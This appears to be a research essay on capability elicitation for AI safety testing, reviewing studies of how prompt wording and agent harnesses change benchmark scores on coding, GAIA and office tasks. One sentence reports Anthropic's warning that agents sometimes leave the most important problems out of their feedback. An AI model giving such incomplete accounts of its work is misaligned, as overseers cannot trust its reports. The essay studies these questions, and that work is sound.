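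The claim that elicitation skill has moved to tools, harnesses and long runs seems right for some decisions and overstated for others. A capable model with a command line can write notes to a file and test its own work, so it can build part of its own harness. But it cannot read output that the harness has cut off or extend its own budget. The tester has to decide how much output to show and how large a budget to set, however good the model is, though some of these decisions are simple settings.

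### Messy tasks

Most of this evidence comes from programming, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check the answer. Some people who discuss AI progress online think elicitation is worse on messier work, such as running a small shop or organising an event through a web browser. Agents on such tasks lose track of the goal or spend hours on a side issue. These errors are rarer when a model writes code in Claude Code, which divides work into subtasks and has had far more engineering effort put into it. On this view, some of the failures come from weak harnesses and a lack of training for such work.

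Others reply that models are worse at using a graphical browser than at writing code, so a higher error rate there is weak evidence about elicitation. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. One suggestion is that safety testers measure a model on the kinds of task it was trained for and cautiously assume that, with better elicitation, it could do as well on messy tasks. This gives a rough bound without requiring skill at eliciting the messy tasks, but testers still have to judge which tasks are equally hard.

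### Is this just software engineering?

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that it takes special skill. Clear error messages, short outputs and well-named functions are ordinary good practice in software. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says the most successful of the dozens of teams the company worked with used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks. The advice and AISI's testing framework are both public. RAND says Claude Code can now write and run attack scripts on demand, though some non-technical users may still find it daunting to install.

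Models can also do some of the tool design. Anthropic gave Claude the transcripts of test runs and let it rewrite the company's internal tools. On tasks kept out of that process, the rewritten tools did better than versions its researchers had written. If this works generally, a tester needs good test tasks and some patience more than a talent for designing tools. But Anthropic's engineers still had to choose realistic tasks and decide what counted as success, and the company warns that agents sometimes leave the most important problems out of their feedback.

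When special knowledge made a difference, it wasn't always knowledge of AI. Glazunov and Brand built Naptime from their experience of how people find security flaws. An outside tester with a good security researcher might do better on such tasks than a developer's employee without one. This weakens the argument that insiders have an advantage because harnesses are becoming more important.

Contrary to the sceptics, competent teams do sometimes elicit models poorly. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code, installing whatever software that requires. The researchers who run the leaderboard specialise in evaluating agents. They published a result for Claude Opus 4.5, and within days Nicholas Carlini sent them a harness using Claude Code that drastically outperformed their own. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that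 they spent three days checking his results, fixed several grading errors and declared the benchmark solved. These specialists had badly underestimated the model, although much of the fix was to use Claude Code, which anyone could install.

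## Whether the wording of prompts still changes results

Both sides of the dispute accept that prompt wording matters less than it used to. Experiments mostly support this for stock phrases such as "think step by step", which do little for reasoning models. But results can still depend heavily on whether the prompt tells the model what the task requires.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the best-known of these phrases on eight models. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Because models often answer the same question differently on different tries, each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly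 without thinking, another told it to think step by step, and a third added nothing to the question.

Three of the eight were reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, asking them to think step by step raised average scores by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made answers take 20–80% longer. These models presumably reason internally under either prompt, so the instruction would add little.

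Some of the other five gained more. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%, while GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4% was not statistically significant. But these gains are relative to a prompt that forbids reasoning. Many recent models reason step by step by default, and Meincke and colleagues report that asking those models to do so had little impact. Much of the apparent gain therefore seems to reflect the harm done by forbidding reasoning. A tester who demands only the answer, perhaps to make grading easier, could underestimate the model.

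Step-by-step thinking also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 tries fell by 17.2%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 10.1%. Meincke and colleagues think reasoning helps with hard questions but introduces occasional errors on easy ones. Inconsistency matters to someone who relies on a single answer, but less to a safety tester checking whether a model can ever do something, because an attacker can often try again.

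There were signs of this in 2024. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) took prompting methods developed mostly on older models and tested them on GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model. On 164 short programming problems, GPT-4o solved 90.4% with a plain prompt and 91.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first. OpenAI did not let users make o1-mini write out its reasoning, so the researchers pasted in GPT-4o's, and o1-mini's score barely changed, from 93.9% to 94.1%. These scores were already close to the maximum, though.

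### Expert personas

Another common tip is to tell the model that it is an expert. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourages this, according to Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the tip on six models, using nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another.

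Expert personas did not reliably raise accuracy. Even a "physics expert" persona improved accuracy little on physics questions, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Unsuitable personas had a larger effect, and telling models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When the prompt assigned the wrong kind of expertise, some models declined to answer on the grounds that they lacked the knowledge, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

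In both Wharton studies, bad wording hurt more than good wording helped. A tester gains more from avoiding obvious mistakes than from finding clever phrases, and avoiding mistakes takes less experience. The refusals are spurious failures of the kind METR's guidelines describe, and anyone who reads the answers will notice them.

Better training doesn't necessarily make models less sensitive to wording. Search Engine Journal describes a different persona study, in which models trained more heavily to follow instructions reacted more strongly to personas. Personas improved these models' safety and tone the most, but also reduced their factual accuracy the most. This account is second-hand, but the result makes sense because a model that follows instructions closely will also follow bad ones.

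Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* points out that personas do change style. This may explain why they seemed to work in one of Wang and colleagues' tests, where models wrote one-sentence descriptions of code. An expert persona raised GPT-4o's average rating for Java code from 4.14 to 4.44 out of 5, but another language model gave the ratings and may have rewarded the style. The same method lowered o1-mini's rating from 4.23 to 3.98.

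Asking a model to criticise and correct its own description had an even more uneven effect. For Python code, it raised GPT-4o's score from 3.71 to 4.46 but lowered o1-mini's from 4.12 to 3.71. GPT-4o with this prompt scored higher than o1-mini did with any prompt in the study, so o1-mini, the newer model, was not simply getting the same benefit without being asked. It seems more likely that the prompt suited o1-mini poorly, although nobody tried adapting it to that model.

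### Older and newer models on the same functions

If wording matters less as models improve, the same prompting technique should help a newer model less than its predecessor. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested this in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* by having three pairs of models write Python functions taken from real software projects.

The researchers compared a plain request with four techniques. The first added two examples of inputs and outputs, and the second asked the model to think step by step. The third, a "contrastive" prompt, also asked for step-by-step thinking and added two correct worked examples and two wrong ones. The researchers made the wrong ones by shuffling names and numbers within a correct explanation. The fourth told the model to think step by step and express its reasoning in code.

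Six models attempted each of 218 functions three times with each of five prompts, producing 19,620 answers. Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 functions because at least one attempt at each had produced no usable code. The table shows how many of the remaining 195 functions each model solved on average with the plain request, and how many more or fewer it solved with each technique.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
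|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the gains shrink or turn negative in newer GPT models but persist in Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The counts only partly support this. GPT-4o gained less from examples than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but slightly more from the contrastive prompt. Both kinds of prompt with examples hurt the older Qwen model and helped the newer one, so Qwen's gains from these prompts began with the newer model. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. With the plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69 functions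 in one run and 75 in another.

The clearest decline is in how much GPT models gain from examples, but even that may have little to do with the models. Rudyk and colleagues found that the two examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate by 4.3 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only 1.3. They were partly repeating a study by Khojah and colleagues, in which the examples raised GPT-4o's success rate on the same functions by 3.9 points. Had GPT-4o gained that much again, there would have been almost no decline.

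The table shows a clearer difference between kinds of technique than between model generations. Telling a model to reason step by step or in code helped Mistral 7B and gained Qwen2 a third of a function, but helped no other model. Both kinds of prompt with examples helped five of the six models.

The newest of these models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. With the plain request, GPT-4o solved only one more function than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the test barely distinguishes their abilities. Mistral Large has about 17 times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, so size, and not only age, could explain that pair's results. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much wording affects the models of 2026.

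### One example of the right format

The largest effect in Wang and colleagues' study came from adding one example to the prompt. They asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to translate functions from Python into Java. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's translations passed none of the tests and o1-mini's passed 8.5%. The models often wrapped the translation in a whole class, while the tests expected a single function. Adding an example of the right format raised the pass rates to 77.6% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o1-mini. When translating from Java to Python, GPT-4o passed about 94% of the tests with or without the example.

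Someone who saw only the first result might have reported that GPT-4o could not translate Python into Java. To correct this, the tester had to look at a few failed translations, see what was wrong and show the model what the tests expected, but did not need any special phrase.

More elaborate prompts contributed little by themselves. In AgentCoder, a system for writing programs, one agent designs tests, another writes the program, and a third runs the tests and reports errors for the second to fix. AgentCoder raised GPT-4o's score on the 164 programming problems from 90.4% with the plain prompt to 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues removed the test results and the rounds of correction, the score fell to 87.8%, lower than with the plain prompt. The gain came from the harness running the code.

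### A long prompt for neuroscience data

Better prompts still help recent models on long tasks. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave coding agents the data, code and paper from each of eight studies of mouse brains. The agents had to convert the data into a common format so that a supplied program could learn to predict the mouse's behaviour and other features of the experiment from brain activity. The conversion involves many small decisions, such as which recordings to leave out, and one wrong decision can make the whole dataset useless.

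The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and later Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A short prompt of about 1,500 words described the task, the output format and the standards for success. A longer one, of about 5,400 words, added a 14-step procedure that included keeping notes, comparing the data with the paper, trying the conversion on two recording sessions first and reviewing the work twice. Zhang and Branson revised the prompt after seeing how agents failed.

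Better prompts and newer models each significantly raised the scores for the agents' decisions. The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91%, though it still made mistakes that spoiled some conversions.

It's debatable how much of this counts as wording, because the revised prompt mainly added information about the task. It listed every category the output should contain, including categories for missing values such as "no lick", and gave the boundaries for sorting measurements into classes. It also stated that the assessors would accept a decision that differed from an expert's if it was equally well justified.

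Some of the earlier failures came from gaps in the instructions. On two datasets, the original agents had the wrong number of categories in all 12 runs, because the expert solution put missing data in a separate category and the agents ignored or excluded it. The newer agents, with the revised prompt, got the number wrong in 2 of 12 runs. Both the models and the prompt had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone. But even a very capable model might not guess that missing data should have its own category unless told.

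The 14-step procedure is closer to traditional prompting, because it tells the agent how to work. Zhang and Branson wrote it after agents in early tests guessed what variables meant from their names and skipped basic checks. If the case for absorption is right, developers should eventually train models to make these checks unprompted.

For now, even explicit instructions don't guarantee that an agent will check. In one dataset, the variable R marked the trials in which the mouse was supposed to lick right. In four of six runs with the long prompt, the agent treated it as showing where the mouse had actually licked.

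The procedure also made agents do more work. In the first set of models, Claude Code used a median of 12 million tokens per run with the long prompt and 5.5 million with the short one, while Codex used 25 million with the long prompt and 13 million with the short one. Part of the benefit may come from the extra computation. Still, someone had to think to tell the agent to check its work, and a larger budget would not have helped an agent that stopped early.

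The measured gain may also be too large. Zhang and Branson revised the prompt after seeing failures on the same eight datasets, whereas METR's guidelines call for a separate set of test tasks. AI judges then scored the agents' decisions against an expert's solution, and often marked a decision wrong only because it differed superficially from the expert's. A prompt that led agents to adopt the expert's conventions would raise these scores even where another choice was just as good. When the researchers compared the converted datasets themselves, the trends were similar, but only one difference was statistically significant.

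### Instructions that training cannot replace

These experiments help to separate phrases meant to change how the model thinks, such as "think step by step" or "you are a world-class physicist", from the rest of prompting. Developers can build the effects of such phrases into the model, as they largely have with step-by-step reasoning.

Testers use other instructions to specify what they want, such as a single Java function or a separate category for missing licks. Developers cannot train all of these preferences into a model in advance, because they depend on the tester's purpose. A better model may work out more from the files or ask a question, so prompts could become shorter. But if the files don't show what the tester wants and nobody answers the question, the model has to guess.

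This distinction also matters when comparing a model's test scores with what people achieve when they use it. Suppose a doctor writes a complete description of a patient with a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and a model correctly suggests meningitis. The patient asks the same model about a bad headache, doesn't mention the other symptoms and is told to rest. The patient using the model has done worse than the model did alone. The patient could have avoided this without any prompting tricks by knowing which symptoms to mention, or the model could have asked about them.

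Results like this would show that ordinary users often get less from a model than it can give. They would be weak evidence about expert testers, who would include the symptoms. In a safety test, the score can overstate what a novice could get from the model if an expert writes the prompt. For example, a biologist testing whether a model can help a novice grow a virus may include a detail that a novice wouldn't know to mention. That detail belongs in the prompt if the tester wants to know the most that the model can do for anyone.

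As with Project Naptime, knowing what to specify depends mostly on understanding the subject rather than AI. Zhang and Branson, who work at a neuroscience research centre, say their benchmark required a scientist who knew enough to study each paper and write the solution.

Staff at AI developers could still know phrases that work unusually well on their own models. The Wharton studies make this seem less likely for exam questions, where changes to the step-by-step prompt had negligible effects. But the studies tested widely known phrases, so they can't rule it out.

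## Whether the harness matters less as models improve

Changing the harness should affect a strong model's score less than a weak one's if developers are training planning and error recovery into their models, but more if only strong models can make use of a rich harness. The mini-SWE-agent scores and Project Naptime give some support to each view, but the mini-SWE-agent comparison combined scores from different teams, and Naptime used models from 2024. Two studies from 2026 ran newer models in more than one harness on the same tasks.

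### A prediction made in advance

Starace registered his predictions before collecting any data. One was that the three frontier models in his study (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would have smaller harness gaps than two mid-tier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). He reasoned that elicitation should matter less when the model is more capable.

The models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Of these, 53 came from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Each model tried every question three times in each of three harnesses:

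- ReAct is a single loop in which the model thinks, calls a tool, reads the result and continues.
- In Planner-Actor-Rater, one model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater accepts the answer or sends it back.
- In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh with the plan and carries it out.

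Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 ran to completion. Most of the rest failed because Anthropic's service began to return an error code that its own software library didn't recognise. This ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning harnesses. Starace therefore calculated the harness gaps both with these lost attempts counted as failures and without them. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

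| Model | Level 1, lost attempts counted as failures | Level 1, lost attempts left out | Level 2, lost attempts counted as failures | Level 2, lost attempts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

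With the lost attempts left out, the Claude models fit the prediction on Level 1, where the gap falls from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. They don't fit it on Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap in the study, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Starace's statistical test showed that harness effects differ between models, but Opus gained more from the planning harnesses than most of the other models did. He rejected his prediction and concluded that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

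That conclusion depends heavily on Opus. The three frontier models have a smaller average gap than Haiku and Sonnet at both levels, however one treats the lost attempts. On Level 2, with those attempts left out, the averages are 17 and 24 points. This comparison uses the two groups in Starace's prediction, though it isn't the test he registered. The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether Opus or Haiku is more sensitive, since the 95% interval for Opus's 28-point gap runs from 21 to 36 points and Haiku's from 17 to 36.

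GPT-5.5 had the highest score with ReAct on Level 2 and the smallest gap between its best and worst harnesses. Its scores didn't differ significantly between any two harnesses at either level. The gap can't be negative, so even three equally good harnesses would show a gap of a few points by chance.

### What produced Opus's 28 points

The planning harnesses also had different tools from ReAct. Starace ran ReAct as the standard GAIA software supplies it, with a command line, Python and a web browser. The planning harnesses replaced the browser with a search tool and added a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of how the harness organises the work.

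Comparing the planning harnesses with each other avoids this problem because they have the same tools. On Level 2, excluding lost attempts, their scores differ by 26.2 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. For the Claude models, this cleaner comparison supports the prediction that Starace rejected. Haiku scored 51% when a rater checked its work and 25% when it had to write a complete plan and follow it. The executor starts from a fresh prompt containing the plan, which may make it hard to recover from a bad one. Gemini fits this pattern less well, because it is a frontier model but scored 11 points higher with the complete plan than with the rater.

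The 28-point difference for Opus is still a harness gap, because tools are part of the harness. A tester who used only the standard set-up would have reported that Opus could answer 56% of the harder questions, when it could answer 84%. But the search tool may account for much of the difference, and replacing a tool takes less skill than designing a new way of working. Across the five models, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on Level 2, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, which would make sense if using a browser takes many small steps. Starace didn't run ReAct with the search tool, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap switching to it alone would close.

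Leaving out the lost attempts may also exaggerate the gap. Starace reports that the fault occurred where compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the model's history, which suggests it mostly affected long runs, and these are often attempts at hard questions. Dropping them would raise the planning harnesses' scores, while ReAct's score still includes its attempts at the same questions. Opus's true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

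Starace had planned to leave reasoning on, but switched it off for every model because the cost was hard to predict. Reasoning models do much of their planning internally, so a planning harness might add less when they can reason. With reasoning off, the study could not test one of the main ways that models might absorb the harness's work.

Starace is also the study's only author. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them. But memorised answers would raise scores in every harness and probably shrink the gaps between harnesses rather than create them.

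### Two harnesses and ten models

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, an open-source coding harness with far more features. The study used five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, and ranked the models in each family by an outside index of coding ability.

On issue repair, the gap mostly narrowed. The models attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.00 percentage points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 (8 tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. These differences are small enough that a few chance results could change the trend.

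The pattern was different for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 little, helped intermediate models such as V3 and V3.1 more, and gave V4-Pro almost no advantage (34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent). Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest models can't use a complex harness reliably and the strongest can solve many tasks without one.

The result for V4-Pro is useful evidence for absorption. The model failed about two-thirds of the tasks in both harnesses, so the fuller harness could have raised the score a lot, but it made almost no difference.

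The pattern reversed on two less familiar kinds of work. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks in which the agent must work out how to use an existing collection of code to reach a practical goal. In ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished program and must write its own version from scratch, which often takes tens of thousands of lines. On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one model family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other.

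Hu and colleagues then ran the strongest model from each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table below includes NanoHarness, their own extension of mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | NanoHarness | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 50.25 | 51.68 | 52.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 51.35 | 52.48 | 52.76 |

OpenCode added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On issue repair, it added 2.67 and 0.6 points for the same two models. Whether the harness still matters for a strong model therefore depends on the task.

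Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. Repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and usually change only a few files. Developers have also focused heavily on this kind of task in recent years and may have trained their models for it. The second explanation fits the earlier point that absorption depends on what developers choose to train models for.

The study is limited because Hu and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off, as Starace did, and included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. To save money, they also cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps per task to 300. With Qwen models, mini-SWE-agent makes about one tool call per step and OpenCode makes more, so a limit on steps favours OpenCode. The effect is probably small, since runs with mini-SWE-agent averaged 104 steps for Qwen3.7-Max and 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

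### Which parts of the harness helped

Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran each version on ProgramBench to find out where the gains came from. Two components clearly helped. Dedicated tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files raised the score by 4.57 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Task-specific subagents, helper agents that the main agent can call, added 5.91 and 4.46 points respectively. One subagent studied how the original program behaved, another compared the copy with the original, and another reviewed the work before submission.

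General subagents lowered both models' scores. Hu and colleagues had based these subagents on the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements and designing the architecture. The useful subagents suited this particular job, so somebody must have worked out what the job required.

A to-do list and a library of written procedures that the agent could open when needed each helped a little. Compressing the history lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.86 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.85. Hu and colleagues think that the summaries lost requirements and details the agent needed later. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, respectively, so they may have stopped too early. Compression is sometimes unavoidable on very long runs, but these results show that it can lower scores a lot when a tester adds it mainly to save money.

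With all its components, NanoHarness added 7.37 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.21 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It used only 16% and 7% more prompt tokens than mini-SWE-agent, respectively, so the gain didn't come mainly from a larger token budget.

Records of individual runs show how the agent's behaviour changed with the harness. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the agent tried the original program 133 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the agent explored too little in mini-SWE-agent. It tried the original only 3 times and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 times and 75% in NanoHarness. These two examples were selected, but they show why "explore more" would be poor general advice for an agent.

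The component tests are some of the better evidence that design skill still matters for capable models. But they used every ProgramBench task, so there were no separate tasks for checking whether the researchers had fitted the helpers to this benchmark. Claude Code also scored slightly higher than NanoHarness with both models, so a tester who installed it would have done as well as the researchers who built their own harness.

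### How score ceilings mislead

Hu and colleagues use figures from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to support the idea that stronger models need less help. OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.47 with Claude Sonnet 4. Part of that decline is automatic, as in the comparison with Anthropic's set-ups, so the gain is again better measured as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures.

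With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.80% of the tasks and failed 47.20%. OpenHands solved 13.60 points more, a gain equal to 29% of mini-SWE-agent's failures. With Claude Sonnet 4, mini-SWE-agent failed 35.07% of the tasks, and OpenHands' gain of 5.47 points equals 16% of those failures. The table repeats the calculation for the other harnesses on Hu and colleagues' list, including one the leaderboard calls "Tools".

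| Harness | Model | mini-SWE-agent score | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 13.60 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.93% | 5.47 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 9.60 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.93% | 4.07 | 12% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.80% | 10.40 | 22% |
| Tools | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.93% | 7.47 | 21% |
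| Tools | Claude Opus 4 | 67.60% | 5.60 | 17% |

OpenHands and SWE-agent helped the newer Sonnet model less, even after this adjustment. "Tools" removed about the same share of failures with both Sonnet models, although its gain in points fell by more than a quarter. The points alone would make this harness look as if it were becoming obsolete. With Opus 4, however, it did remove a smaller share of failures.

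The share of failures that a harness fixes can mislead too, because some failures can't be fixed by any harness. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have tests that reject correct answers, and that a harness always fixes a third of the fixable failures. An older model fails 40 tasks, of which 30 are fixable, so the harness fixes 10, or 25% of all failures. A newer model fails 20, of which 10 are fixable, so the share falls to about 17% even though the harness still fixes a third of the fixable failures.

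Scores near zero cause a similar problem. If a harness tripled every model's ratio of successes to failures, a model that solves 1% of tasks would rise to 3%, one that solves 50% to 75%, and one that solves 95% to 98%. The gap between scores with and without the harness would grow and then shrink as models improved, even if they all used the harness equally well. Researchers would therefore see the gap shrink on an easy benchmark and grow on a hard one.

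This could explain some of Starace's results. On Level 1, Opus scored more than 80% in every harness once he left out the lost attempts, so there was little room for a gap between harnesses. On Level 2, it scored 56% with ReAct. Starace gives this ceiling effect as one of two possible explanations. The other is that a poor harness wastes more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard. He says his data can't settle the matter.

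Hu and colleagues found that the harness mattered more for some kinds of task than for others, and ceiling effects don't easily explain the difference. With mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34% on issue repair and 45% on ProgramBench, both far from 0% and 100%. Switching to OpenCode added less than 1 point on issue repair but more than 7 on ProgramBench. The two benchmarks measure success somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the kind of work itself affects how much the harness matters.

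### When a harness holds a strong model back

A bad harness can lower a strong model's score much more than a weak model's, which is already low. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) shows this on tasks that require reasoning over very long texts. It compared several harnesses with direct inference, in which the model answers without a harness.

| Model | Direct inference | Best harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
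| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% | 8 |

The best harness helped the strongest model least, which fits the case for absorption: GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 8 points over its score with no harness. But it scored only 40.5% in OpenCode and 43% in a ReAct loop, well below its score with no harness, so the gap between its best and worst harnesses was 27.5 points. On one task, finding the odd memo out, it scored 44% with no harness, 100% with mini-SWE-agent and 10% with OpenCode.

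The elicitation gap and the harness gap can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 8 points below its best with no harness, but a tester who assumed that any well-known harness is better than none could have chosen one that left it 27.5 points below.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran models in seven harnesses and found that the models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. The best model, GPT Sol, had a standard deviation of 1.93 points. But its score included partial credit, and the share of tasks it completed with full credit varied by 9.12 points. An agent may do most of a job in every harness but finish it in only some, and an average of partial scores will hide much of this difference.

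Partial credit can also make a model look more useful than it is. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that took investment bankers five hours on average, such as building a financial model and the accompanying slides. GPT-5.4, the best model tested, met just over half of the grading criteria, but bankers judged none of its work ready for a client. For safety testers, a break-in that fails at the last step may be a serious warning, but it isn't a successful attack, so they need to know which harness lets the model finish.

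### The same pattern in other model families

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Harness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 | 92.3 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.2 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
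| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.3 | 79.3 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.8 | 79.7 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 74.2 | 80.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 0.9 |

A model's strength doesn't predict the size of its gap here. Opus 4.8 had both the highest score and the largest gap, while GPT-5.5, also a strong model, had a small one. The newer Opus and GLM models were more sensitive to the harness than their predecessors. Opus 4.7 had a large gap and GPT-5.5 a small one, as on the harder questions in Starace's study, which used different tasks and harnesses.

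These scores are the best of three runs, so they are sensitive to luck. Li and colleagues also report a score that takes the best of three attempts at each task separately. On that measure, the gap falls to 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 8.6 for Opus 4.7, but rises to 10.2 for GPT-5.5. Some of the original gap for Opus therefore arose because it succeeded less reliably in some harnesses. If a safety tester assumes that an attacker can try several times, the smaller gaps for Opus are more relevant, and the contrast between the model families is weaker.

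Models in the same family can also differ in how much the harness affects them, even when their average performance is about the same. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether four open models followed conduct rules in a simulated bank, using five harnesses. Compliance varied across harnesses by 8.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.9 points for its successor, V4.1 Flash, although both averaged about 88%. The study measured compliance rather than capability, and the overall evidence that harness effects differed between the four models fell just short of statistical significance.

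*It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports 432 runs with models of several sizes and also rejects a steady decline in the harness's importance as models improve. A frontier chat model did better with a light harness, a frontier reasoning model did better with a strict one, and a very small model's performance was stable across all the harnesses. The paper concludes that a model's type matters as well as its strength. But it tested only one frontier model of each type, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the two.

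Training may explain some of the differences between model families. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites research in which agents trained in a minimal harness did much worse when their tools changed, while training with the harness in mind made agents better even in unfamiliar settings. If so, a model's sensitivity to its harness depends partly on the variety of harnesses its developer used in training, which outsiders usually don't know.

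### What task difficulty and model family explain

Task difficulty explains why the same model can look sensitive to the harness in one study and insensitive in another. Opus 4.7's gap between harnesses was about 3 points on GAIA's easier questions, excluding lost attempts, and 14 to 28 on the harder ones. But a hard task doesn't always make the harness matter. Issue repair was hard for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it still gained almost nothing from a fuller harness.

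The cause of the failures probably matters more. A harness can fix many spurious failures, such as submitting work unchecked, but it can overcome few real limits. In Huyut's bank, for example, one harness had a second copy of the model review each action before it happened. This raised the share of disputed payments the model handled correctly from 69% to 88%. It didn't help with requests to cancel a credit agreement, where the model had to work out whether 14 days had passed, presumably because the reviewer miscounted the days too. The models got 67% to 71% of these requests right in every harness.

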